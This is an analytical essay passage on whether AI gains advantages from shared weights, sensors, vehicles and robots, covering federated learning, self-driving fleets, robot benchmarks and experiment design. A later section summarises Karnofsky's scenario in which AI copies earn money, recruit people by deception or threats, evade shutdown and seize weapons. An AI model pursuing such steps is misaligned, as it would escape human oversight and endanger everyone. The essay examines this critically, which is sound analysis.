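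AI companies already train large models this way, with copies on thousands of chips in a data centre. The method also works on phones. In 2018, Andrew Hard and colleagues at Google described a keyboard model that learned from 1.5 million phones to suggest the next word. Each phone trained a copy of the model on its owner's typing and sent back only the changes to the weights.

Hinton's comparison of a trillion bits with a hundred is less convincing than the rule itself, because the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much is learned. A 50-kilobyte picture contains 400,000 bits. A gradient calculated from it may fill a trillion numbers, but it can't contain more information about the world than the picture did. The picture contains 4,000 times as much information as a hundred-bit sentence, and people can send each other pictures too. The real advantage of the copies is that none of them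 has to study what the others have studied.

Extra copies also help less once the average is accurate. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2018 that the number of updates a model needs is roughly

$$S = S_{min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{crit}}{B}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of examples that all the copies together study for each update, $S_{min}$ is the smallest number of updates that could ever be enough, and $B_{crit}$ depends on the task. When $B$ equals $B_{crit}$, training takes twice the minimum. With a hundred times as many copies it takes 1.01 times the minimum, so training is only about twice as fast. $B_{crit}$ tends to be larger for harder tasks, which can therefore use more copies.

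### One car's mistake

The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a broader version of the argument in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, which Cruz quotes at length in the newspaper column *Doctors and drivers will lose jobs*. Harari thinks it is wrong to compare one human driver with one self-driving car, because the cars will form a network with the advantages of connectivity and updatability. Two cars approaching the same junction are part of a single algorithm, so they are less likely to misread each other. If a laboratory produces a new medicine, a network can update ten billion AI doctors within a split second.

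For an update of this sort, somebody writes down the new speed limit or dose and software distributes it, so the network doesn't have to learn anything from experience. Human doctors get such news by e-mail, but they still have to read and remember it.

Mo Gawdat, a former executive at Google X, Google's experimental projects lab, describes something closer to learning. In a webcast by the finance company Walker & Dunlop, he says that when a human corrects a self-driving car's mistake, every intelligent car learns not to make it. He also tells a story about robot arms that failed for weeks to pick up toys. Then one arm gripped a soft yellow ball and showed it to the camera. Suddenly all the arms could grip the ball, and soon they could grip every toy.

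Learning was more gradual in the best-documented Google experiment of this kind. Sergey Levine and colleagues reported in 2016 that up to 14 robot arms had made over 800,000 attempts to grip objects in about two months, and that they had retrained one network on the pooled attempts. Gawdat may be remembering a different experiment, but in this one a single successful grip would have changed the average very little.

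His claim about cars requires, first, that the cars share a design. A gradient from one network is useless to another with a different arrangement of weights, so a Tesla can't learn from a Waymo taxi's gradients. Companies could instead share their recordings, and each could train its own model on all of them. The Open X-Embodiment collaboration tried this in 2023 with data from 22 types of robot. In laboratories that had little data of their own, a model trained on the shared collection succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the laboratories' own methods. Robotics researchers published that data for everyone, but competing taxi companies have little reason to do the same.

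The recordings also have to contain something the model can't yet predict. A model that already predicts an empty motorway correctly learns almost nothing from another hour of it. If one car in a thousand records a child running out from behind an ice-cream van, plain averaging gives that event a thousandth of the influence on the next update. Engineers get round this by searching the fleet's recordings for similar scenes and including them in training far more often than they occur on the road. This works well, but people or software must first recognise that the event was important.

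Lessons can also conflict. *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, an opinion piece in the Korean newspaper OhmyNews, objects that data on one server may push a weight down while data on another pushes it up. Averaging the two changes can give a bad result. For example, if British cars learn to keep left and French cars learn to keep right, averaging the two would put a car in the middle of the road. The pooled model can learn both rules only if its input includes something that identifies the country, such as road signs.

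In late 2025, Waymo's taxis in Austin, Texas, showed how slowly a fleet can learn from a mistake. The local school district recorded about 20 cases of the taxis illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Some happened after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them, because every car had the same fault and the change did not remove it from any of them. In December, the company issued a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles, which meant another software update.

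Harari anticipated the danger that a single AI system's wrong judgement, unlike a human doctor's, might kill every patient in the world. His answer is to run many algorithms on the same network, so that a patient who distrusts the IBM doctor can ask the Baidu doctor. This would help only to the extent that the two learned separately, since shared training would increase the chance that they make the same mistake.

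### Models that stop learning

Hinton's rule needs weights that can change, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) notes that companies normally freeze a language model after training. OhmyNews disputes Hinton's suggestion that when one copy learns something, all the others know it, because a chatbot that remembers a user's dog is usually rereading a saved conversation. The company may later train a new version on some conversations, but the lesson then takes months to reach the other copies.

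Some deployed systems learn quickly from use. In 2022, engineers at ByteDance described a recommendation system that sends part of its updated weights to the computers serving users about once a minute. The company behind Cursor, a program for writing software, reported in September 2025 that it could release a new version of its code-suggestion model and collect people's responses in about two hours. The model learned from which suggestions programmers accepted, and the resulting version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. Both systems get a clear signal within seconds, when somebody watches a video or accepts a line of code, but a chatbot that gives legal advice might have to wait two years for a court's verdict to show whether its advice was good.

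There are good reasons to freeze a model. If it keeps learning from users, they can teach it bad habits on purpose, as they did with Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay, which the company withdrew in 2016 within a day of its launch. A network that trains on new material also tends to lose older skills. Retraining on the old and new data together prevents this, but requires having kept the old data.

For factory sensors that is often impossible, because the machines produce too much data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on maintenance records from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations introduced over five years. Continual learning methods outperformed the alternatives, which included plain further training and a separate model for each configuration, and they cut cost-related measures by more than 40 per cent. This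 is a real gain from sensor data, but the task was narrow and the cost of each kind of error was known.

In October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research presented a "sleep" phase for language models, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. Between sleep phases, the model holds new information in short-term components. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into previously unused weights, and trains on examples it generates. In one test, the model learned several unfamiliar languages one after another and lost almost none of its skill in the earlier ones. Google had not yet used the method in its products, and their models still had a fixed cutoff date.

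Synapse, a system from the Georgia Institute of Technology, updates a model's knowledge of events. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers invented elections, typhoons and football results for the years 2030 to 2035, so that they could not be in any model's training data. Synapse used a second model to write articles and questions about these events for further training. One model, Gemma 3, then answered 79 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for an alternative method. An ordinary database search was sometimes more reliable for exact figures, such as the wind speed in a hurricane.

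In November, Jiajun Fan and colleagues at six American universities claimed that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them without any training, according to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Its best edit raised its score on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Downes thought the paper might one day be seen as a major turning point. But in the main set of eight sessions, the model submitted only three edits and withdrew five. Each session restarted from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and by late November nobody had independently repeated the result.

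Robots may need to adapt before the next version of their model is ready. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model that can adapt while it plans a robot's movements, for instance when an object weighs less than expected. Such an adjustment helps the robot that made it, but would help other robots only if somebody also found a way to collect and combine such adjustments.

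### Forty-four hours

Sharing weights can also take a long time. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a link that carries 100 megabits a second, sending them takes

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{10^{8}} = 160{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

which is about 44 hours. Training a large model takes many thousands of updates, so copies of this size in people's homes could never share after each one. Links inside a data centre are thousands of times faster, which is why the copies usually train there.

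One solution is to share less often. In 2023, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, which works roughly like this:

1. Every site starts from the same weights and trains its own copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others.
2. Each site compares its weights with the starting ones and sends out the difference.
3. The system averages these differences and uses the result, together with the direction of earlier rounds, to update the shared weights.
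4. All the sites load the new weights and begin again.

With eight copies, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In further experiments in 2025, the penalty for infrequent communication shrank as models grew. By then, Prime Intellect, a company that develops distributed training, had used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers across three continents.

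If a step takes ten seconds, 500 steps take 83 minutes. Two data centres with a 10-gigabit link could send a trillion weights within that time, in 27 minutes. The same transfer would take 44 hours over a home's 100-megabit connection.

Cars use smaller models, and one with a billion weights would take less than three minutes to send over the same 100-megabit link. Some updates may also change only a small fraction of the weights. The Rio Times describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of a small model's weights and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. If the same proportion of a trillion-weight model's weights changed, they would take about 26 seconds to send, plus perhaps a minute for the list of their positions.

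The copies often don't need to exchange weights. A car can send a video clip instead, since twenty seconds of compressed video is about five megabytes. The company trains the model in its data centre and later sends the new weights to every car. This is slower than the instant sharing Hinton describes, but it gives engineers time to check what the model has learned before a million cars act on it.

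### A learner driver and a fleet

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, raised a different objection to Hinton's argument in a 2023 blog post. Sharing multiplies what each copy learns from its own data, so the advantage shrinks if a copy learns far less from each experience than a person does. If a copy needs a thousand experiences to learn what a person learns from one, it takes a thousand copies sharing what they learn just to match one person.

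An AI can get more practice by running copies in many cars at once. A learner who practises for 50 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour drives 1,500 miles. A million cars that each travel 30 miles a day cover 20,000 times that distance in a day. Even a very inefficient learner could make progress with that much practice, provided that the roads differ enough for the extra miles to be useful.

It is also unclear how inefficiently the copies learn. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern (2024) finds it puzzling that neural networks need several orders of magnitude more training data than people seem to, yet appear to be about as good as people at learning from little data in like-for-like comparisons, such as learning an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. The learner driver has also spent 17 years watching how objects and other people move, so some of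 the apparent difference may come from earlier learning that isn't counted in the 50 hours.

### Tesla and Waymo

Self-driving cars come closest to testing Gawdat's claim on a large scale. Tesla has sold millions of cars with cameras and collects data from them, while Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs a much smaller fleet of taxis. The mileage and safety figures come from the companies and date from late 2025.

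| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | About 7 billion miles, with a driver supervising | 127 million miles, with nobody driving |
| Main sensors | About 8 cameras | 29 cameras, 5 laser scanners and 6 radars |
| First public rides without staff in the car | January 2026 | October 2020 |
| Safety, compared with human drivers | About seven times as far between major collisions | 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries |

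Waymo offered driverless rides before Tesla despite having driven far fewer miles, so mileage isn't all that matters. Waymo had driven only about 20 million miles on public roads at the start of 2020, the year it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Tesla had over three billion miles when it began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, and it still kept an employee in each car.

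Tesla's and Waymo's safety figures measure different things. A Tesla owner is supposed to take over before a crash, so Tesla's figure reflects the car and driver together, and it includes many easy motorway miles. Waymo compares its taxis with people driving in the same cities. A peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million driverless miles found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, though most of the researchers worked for Waymo. Deaths are too rare to compare yet. The American death rate is about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so one would expect only one or two deaths in the distance Waymo had covered.

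Comparing Waymo with Tesla can't show how much data helps, because the companies differ in many other ways. Waymo's laser scanners measure distances directly, while Tesla's software has to estimate them from camera images. Waymo also prepares detailed maps, limits its service to certain areas, and has staff who can advise a car remotely when its software can't resolve a situation. It trains and tests that software on billions of simulated miles. Teslas send back only a small part of what their cameras record, so Tesla's software learns from only a fraction of the seven billion miles driven. The companies may also have set different safety standards for letting a car carry people without a driver.

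A better test changes the amount of data and keeps the rest the same. Waymo's researchers published such a test in 2025, using 500,000 hours of driving. They trained models of different sizes to predict how cars and pedestrians would move, and to plan a route among them. Prediction errors fell steadily as the models, data and computing power grew together. For the best results, the model had to grow about one and a half times as fast as the data. A company that only added cars to its fleet would therefore gain less than one that also trained larger models. Training on the movements of other people's passing cars also improved the planning, so a car can learn from the traffic around it as well as from its own trips.

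### Robots by the hour

Robot hands have far less recorded experience than cars, because nobody sold millions of them before the software worked. For the 2025 conference paper *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Fanqi Lin and colleagues recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water. They tested the robots in places and with objects the robots had not encountered in training. Performance rose predictably with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Beyond a moderate number of demonstrations for each place and object, additional ones added little. Four people could collect enough varied data in one afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90 per cent of the time at two of the tasks.

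The company Physical Intelligence found something similar in homes. It trained its model π0.5 (2025) on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing household tasks, along with much more data from other robots and the web. After training in about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in an unfamiliar home as one that had trained in that home. In the first phase of training, 97.6 per cent of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework.

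Both results support the access argument, since a worldwide network would offer more variety than any laboratory could. They also suggest that connecting a few hundred well-chosen kitchens might provide much of the benefit of connecting a hundred million.

The company Generalist AI used much more data for its model GEN-0 in November 2025. It reported 270,000 hours of people and robots handling real objects, about 31 years of continuous recording, and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. More data reliably reduced the larger models' errors when they learned new tasks, but the smallest models stopped improving as the data grew. These are the company's own measurements, and some of them show how well the model predicted the next movement rather than whether it completed the task.

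In 2026, researchers at Nvidia reported in *EgoScale* that robots can also learn from recordings of people. They trained a model on over 20,000 hours of first-person video, along with the hand movements of the people filming. The model's prediction error fell by a similar amount each time they doubled the data, and the training raised a robot's average success rate by 54 per cent compared with no such training. If each equal gain requires doubling the data, though, going from 20,000 hours to 20 million would bring only about ten more such gains.

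### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, thinks sensory data is what language models lack. He has compared the amount of text that a large model reads with what a child sees. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he assumed that the two optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second:

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

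Ten trillion tokens of text, at about two bytes each, make $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, so on this count the child has taken in more than 50 times as much data as the model. LeCun later used a figure of 2 megabytes a second for the optic nerves, which cuts the child's total to a tenth.

Gwern finds such comparisons unconvincing because most of what people see is repetitive. Pictures can usually be reduced to a few hundred or thousand tokens, and fairly small models learn to handle them. At Google's low-detail rate of 70 tokens per picture, and one picture a second, the child's 16,000 hours come to about four billion tokens, or 1/2,500 of the model's text. One picture a second misses a lot of movement, but even thirty a second would give the child fewer tokens than the model. So whether the child or the model has had more data depends almost entirely on how one counts.

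Gwern also argues that deaf and blind people often have normal fluid intelligence, which would be hard to explain if the amount of sensory data were critical. He adds that training models on pictures or sound as well hasn't much changed how fast they improve as they get larger. He writes that training on robot data had shown no transfer to other tasks, while robots had gained a lot from models trained on text. Most of the studies he cites date from 2021 to 2024.

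Newer work supports him on the rate of improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), Mustafa Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most of them on text and pictures together from the start. The models improved with size and data much as text-only models do. In *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Junlin Han and colleagues found that models trained only on text had picked up abilities useful for reasoning about pictures, mainly from text about code, mathematics and science. Training on text helped them less with learning to recognise what is in a picture.

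His claim that there is no transfer now looks too strong. *EgoScale* found that robots benefit greatly from video of people, although the human and robot data both concern hands and objects. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), by Shengbang Tong and colleagues, reports that visual data and text complement each other in training, and that vision needs much more data than language as models grow.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, is also a good example for his side. The model learned from over a million hours of internet video by predicting missing parts. After only 62 more hours of robot recordings, it could plan the movements of robot arms in two laboratories it had never trained in. It successfully moved objects to a new place in roughly two thirds to four fifths of attempts. It needed very little robot data because the video had already taught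 it a lot about how things move, which text conveys badly. The tests did not cover mathematics or law, where models trained mostly on text have made their largest gains.

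## Acting through vehicles and robots

Vehicles, robots and other actuators give an AI power, and they also let it learn things it can't learn by observation alone. For example, a camera can't show whether a closed box is full, but the AI can find out by lifting the box with a robot arm.

### A drug for the sickest patients

Suppose an AI reads the records of 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors gave a new drug to 1,000 of them, mostly those who were severely ill. The drug lowers the risk of death from 40 to 30 per cent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 per cent in mild ones.

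| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 240 of 800 | 80 of 200 |
| Mildly ill | 10 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| All | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

If the records show only who took the drug and who died, the AI sees just the bottom row, and the drug looks dangerous. Ten million more records of the same kind would make the wrong answer more precise but would not correct it.

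An experiment corrects it by using a coin toss to decide who gets the drug. Each group will then have about 500 severe and 500 mild cases. About 175 patients will die with the drug (17.5 per cent) and 250 without it (25 per cent).

The AI can also get the right answer without an experiment if the records include how ill each patient was. It then works out the death rate for each level of illness $s$ and weights it by how common that level is:

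$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid \text{drug}, s)\,P(s) = 0.30 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.175$$

The "do" is computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for giving the drug regardless of the patient's condition. An extra sensor, such as a blood test, can sometimes replace an experiment, but only if there is a record of everything that affected both the doctor's choice and the patient's chances. A doctor may have prescribed the drug because a patient looked grey, and never written that down. Assigning the drug by coin toss balances such causes on average, even the ones nobody has thought of.

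Mistakes like this have happened with large amounts of data. Observational studies suggested for years that hormone therapy after menopause protected women from heart disease. In 2002, a trial with over 16,000 women found slightly more heart disease among those who took a common combination of hormones. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the women who chose the therapy in the earlier studies were already healthier and better off.

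Some experiments don't need a robot. A web company can show two versions of a page to different visitors, and an AI with access to the site could do the same. A drug trial mostly needs willing patients, pharmacists and an ethics committee's approval, and connecting an AI to more devices doesn't provide these.

### Experiments that take years

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. It would need new experiments, and experiments on cells take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

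Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expects far more from AI than Kelly does, accepts much of this. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five limits on the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thinks a very capable AI would gradually find ways around many of these limits, though not the laws of physics. He estimates that such an AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

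Suppose a new drug takes 12 years to develop, with two spent thinking and ten spent growing cells, recruiting patients and waiting. An AI that thought instantly would shorten the project to ten years. To make ten times as much progress, it would have to cut the waiting or run many more projects at once. Kelly's objection is therefore much stronger against hopes for a quick first cure than against hopes for a hundred cures that all arrive after ten years.

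Running experiments in parallel and choosing them well can save a lot of time. If one of 1,000 compounds kills a bacterium and each test takes a week, a researcher with one dish who tests the compounds one by one may need 999 weeks, or about 19 years. The researcher could find it in ten weeks by testing half the compounds together, then half of the remaining candidates, and so on.

With ten dishes, the researcher needs only one week. The researcher numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and assigns one digit position to each dish. Each dish gets every compound that has a 1 in its position. The dishes where the bacteria die show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, provided that the compounds don't interfere with each other. A thousand dishes would give the same answer in the same week, so good reasoning makes 990 of them unnecessary. But no design can take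 less than a week, because the bacteria take that long to grow.

Parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the previous one. A laboratory mouse lives for two to three years, so five successive experiments on lifespan take over a decade. Researchers could end each experiment earlier if a measurement in young mice predicted their lifespan, but they would first have to check the predictions by following some mice until they died.

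Simulation is the other way to save time. Kelly grants that it can pick out the most promising experiments, but says that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. That is true, but the omission is often harmless. Engineers test bridges on computers without simulating every atom, and Aardvark Weather forecasts days of weather in about a second. Still, it is hard to know what is safe to leave out. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a warehouse robot whose developers had assumed in simulation that people would always walk to the nearest robot. They didn't, and the small difference badly affected the robot's performance. Another company's walking robot coped with almost every floor until it met an unusually rough carpet.

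If experiments are the bottleneck, as Kelly argues, an AI with thousands of laboratories would learn faster than the same AI without them, so access to actuators may be more useful than access to another billion cameras. But how fast it learned would still depend on how quickly cells grow and mice respond to treatment, as it would for a pharmaceutical company with the same laboratories.

### Butter, a beach ball and the laundry

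How much power an AI gets from robots depends first on how well it can control them. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner. Each model chose simple actions such as "drive", "rotate" or "take a photo", so it needed no skill at motor control or handling objects. The job was to deliver butter in an office. The researchers tested five parts of the job separately, as well as the whole job, and gave each model five attempts at each of these six tasks.

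The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 per cent of its attempts, while a version of Gemini with extra training for robots completed 27 per cent. Three people who steered the same robot from a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building in advance, averaged 95 per cent. None of the models detected that the person waiting for the butter had moved. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and drove the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could take the butter.

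These results are over a year old, and Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) and its successor show how fast some of the skills have improved. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees with little experience of robots split into two teams, only one of which could use Claude. Each team had to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball autonomously.

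In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, most of the same programming tasks with almost no human help. It finished four of them in under ten minutes, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without. Most of this work was finding out how to connect to the robot dog's sensors and writing code for them, which suits a language model well. But Opus 4.7 failed to get the dog to fetch the ball. It could move the dog behind the ball and knock the ball in roughly the right direction, but it did not correct the ball's course as a person with a controller does. An experienced roboticist was able to program the dog to fetch the ball.

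Models have also had trouble judging space. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* tested 15 models on five skills a drone needs to find and follow a person indoors. The best model, Claude Fable 5, could match or beat programs written by a team of people and AI on four of the skills, though on average it did so on only three. It reached about half the required level at building a map of the rooms from video. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than the team's program did, but it also flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

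In a September 2026 test called DrivingBench, three models took turns controlling a real Toyota Corolla in a car park, with a person ready to brake. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the roughly 150-metre course, on its second attempt and averaging 1.5 kilometres an hour, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină*. Waymo's taxis drive far better because engineers built their software for driving.

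In the most recent test, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), nine models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. For each task, a model had five practice runs, from which it could keep its notes and code, and then ten scored runs in new rooms, with partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100 and fully succeeded in 61 of 100 runs. It played every melody on a toy piano correctly. But none of the nine models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack.

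Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models moved boxes only by pressing them between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers. She also reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 46.1 points. A newer model scored 25 points higher on the same robot with the same camera.

A better connection can also greatly improve the same model's performance. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra had to stand three bottles upright using two real robot arms. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software, and in all 10 with new software that let it set the speed and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average cost of an attempt fell from $164 to $13. The improvement came from a better way to use the same two arms. This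 is one of the clearest cases of access making a given model more able, though ten attempts is a small sample.

Robot control is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks and reports that the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months. Language models now hold the first two places in its ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots. However, Playground sells such evaluations, and a slightly different mix of tasks could change which system leads a ranking of this kind. Understanding Robots notes that GPT-6 Astra briefly led another robot benchmark because it did very well on tasks that required general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, while specialised models were better at precise movements.

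### Five million robots and 3.6 billion workers

Even a model that could control any robot would have few to use. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that about five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. The federation also counted humanoid robots for the first time. DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja* reports that companies sold only about 7,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 for industrial and professional use, many of them to buyers who wanted them to produce training data.

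Driverless taxis are about as rare. At the end of 2025, Waymo had roughly 3,000, and the Chinese operators Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide had about 1,000 each. These fleets have probably grown since. The 338 million connected cars add little, because an outside program can typically locate or unlock an ordinary car but not drive it.

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, which gives these rough ratios:

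| Machines | Number | Workers per machine |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use, 2025 | 5 million | 720 |
| Humanoids sold for work, 2025 | 7,000 | 510,000 |
| Driverless taxis, end of 2025 | 6,000 | 600,000 |

Robots are more common in factories. For every 10,000 manufacturing employees in 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots, or about one for every 37 employees, and Asia had 131, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways*.

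A robot can also work all week. If the world's five million industrial robots never stopped, they would work as many hours as 21 million people with 40-hour weeks, or 0.6 per cent of the world's workforce. If each robot also did as much in an hour as five people, the figure would be 3 per cent, which is a generous upper limit on what an AI could do by controlling them all.

The share that a general AI could usefully direct today is much smaller, though nobody has measured it. Most industrial robots repeat a fixed program in a space that engineers arranged for one job. With the owner's permission, a language model could write a new program, but a welding arm would still need a different tool and production line to pack medicines. In a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that robots that move from place to place are already in commercial use, but that the robots companies deploy still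 can't do most industrial and household tasks. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3 per cent.

The federation expects factories to install 806,000 robots in 2029, which would bring the total to about eight million if none went out of service. The number of humanoids could grow much faster, from a tiny base. Bank of America forecasts deliveries of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, although its forecast for such a young market is little more than a guess.

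### Power without greater intelligence

An AI doesn't need robots to have power, because it can pay or persuade people to act for it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, relied on this in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI systems could overpower humanity even if none of them was cleverer than a skilled person. His argument runs roughly like this:

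1. A company trains an AI that can do anything a person can do by working remotely at a computer.
2. Training takes far more computing power than running the finished model, so the company can use the same chips to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.
3. The copies earn money, rent more chips and find more efficient ways to run, until there are billions of them.
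4. They recruit people by payment, deception or threats, and use these people's property to run servers and factories that nobody else can easily shut down.
5. If the copies worked together against humanity, they could build or take over enough weapons to win.

Karnofsky doesn't try to show here that AI systems would want to do this. He only asks what would happen if they did.

His number of copies comes from a forecast of how much computing power the first such AI would need, but present-day chips give a similar one. A model with 100 billion active parameters that writes ten tokens a second needs about $2 \times 10^{12}$ operations a second. At the rate assumed for watching cameras, one H100 could run 200 copies. Writing usually makes much poorer use of a chip than reading pictures does, so 20 copies is a safer guess. The 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could then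 run

$$1.6 \times 10^7 \times 20 = 320 \text{ million copies}$$

No company owns all those chips, however, and a model of that size might not be able to do everything a remote worker can.

The later steps are less certain. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, as Waymo's taxis did with school buses, so 300 million copies may achieve much less than 300 million different people. The copies would also depend on people to run power stations and repair chips, at least until there were far more capable robots than today. People might try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky argues that a large population of AIs could probably find somewhere safe to run. Hundreds of millions of copies would find it hard to do this unnoticed, but a smaller number could hide much more easily. He also expects companies to have put AI in charge of many robots and weapons by then because it is profitable,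 which would give the copies much of the access they needed.

His argument doesn't require a copy to solve any problem that a skilled person couldn't. An army can defeat a country whose people are just as clever as the soldiers. Similarly, an AI connected to every vehicle, robot and power station could be dangerous even if the connections didn't make it more intelligent, so showing that it isn't very clever wouldn't prove that it is safe.

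Hundreds of millions of cooperating copies might be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, even if each was only as clever as a person, if they coordinated well enough to outperform humanity's institutions. But that ability would come from the training that made each copy capable and the chips that ran them, and the copies could have it without being connected to any cameras or robots.

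## Humans who use the same network

The last premise of the access argument, asymmetry, says that an AI would gain more from the world's records, sensors and devices than people do. But people built that network and already use it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ measure how well the AI solves problems without and with the network, and $H_0$ and $H_1$ do the same for people, the premise is

$$A_1 - A_0 > H_1 - H_0$$

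An AI that was ahead of humans before it was connected would stay ahead if the network helped both equally, but access wouldn't explain its lead. Sometimes access does help both equally, as when a sensor warns of a machine failure and the factory saves the same amount whether an AI or a caretaker answers the alarm. The AI gains more when a task requires reading, watching or comparing more than a person can manage.

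### 6,600 working lives

In a 2019 review, the psychologist Marc Brysbaert estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would read about 1.1 billion words in 40 years. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has processed roughly 7.5 trillion words, about as many as 6,600 such people would read in 40 years.

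An institution could employ 6,600 readers, but it couldn't merge their memories. Each reader would know a small part of the whole, and they would have to talk to find out which parts belonged together. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example of this going badly in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against thousands of people, who coordinated in an online forum led by four chess masters, and he won. Yudkowsky blames the slowness of human speech. But the crowd also chose its moves by vote, which is a poor way to follow a plan, so a well-run institution should get more out of its members.

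Attention is just as limited. A guard who can follow four monitors gains nothing from a fifth unless something alerts him when to look at it. Software can do that for a fire or a break-in, which removes much of the AI's advantage. It helps less with patterns that appear only across many feeds, such as one van passing forty schools. The guard would have to think of that pattern and search for it, while an AI with all the sightings in one database could test thousands of patterns overnight.

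People also leave a lot of available help unused. Narayanan's slides, in *AI as Normal Technology*, report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Those figures are from August 2024 and have surely risen. An AI system, unlike most people, can consult its sources every time they might help.

These are good reasons to expect asymmetry. How much it matters depends on who is on the human side.

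### The sprouts of 2011

In May 2011, a strain of *E. coli* began to spread in northern Germany, infecting nearly 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Officials first blamed Spanish cucumbers. Interviews with patients were misleading because few remembered eating sprouts, which restaurants often use as a garnish. The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, then found groups who had eaten at the same restaurant, established what each person had ordered, and asked the chef what was in every dish. Guests whose meals contained sprouts were almost nine times as likely to have fallen ill as those whose meals did not.

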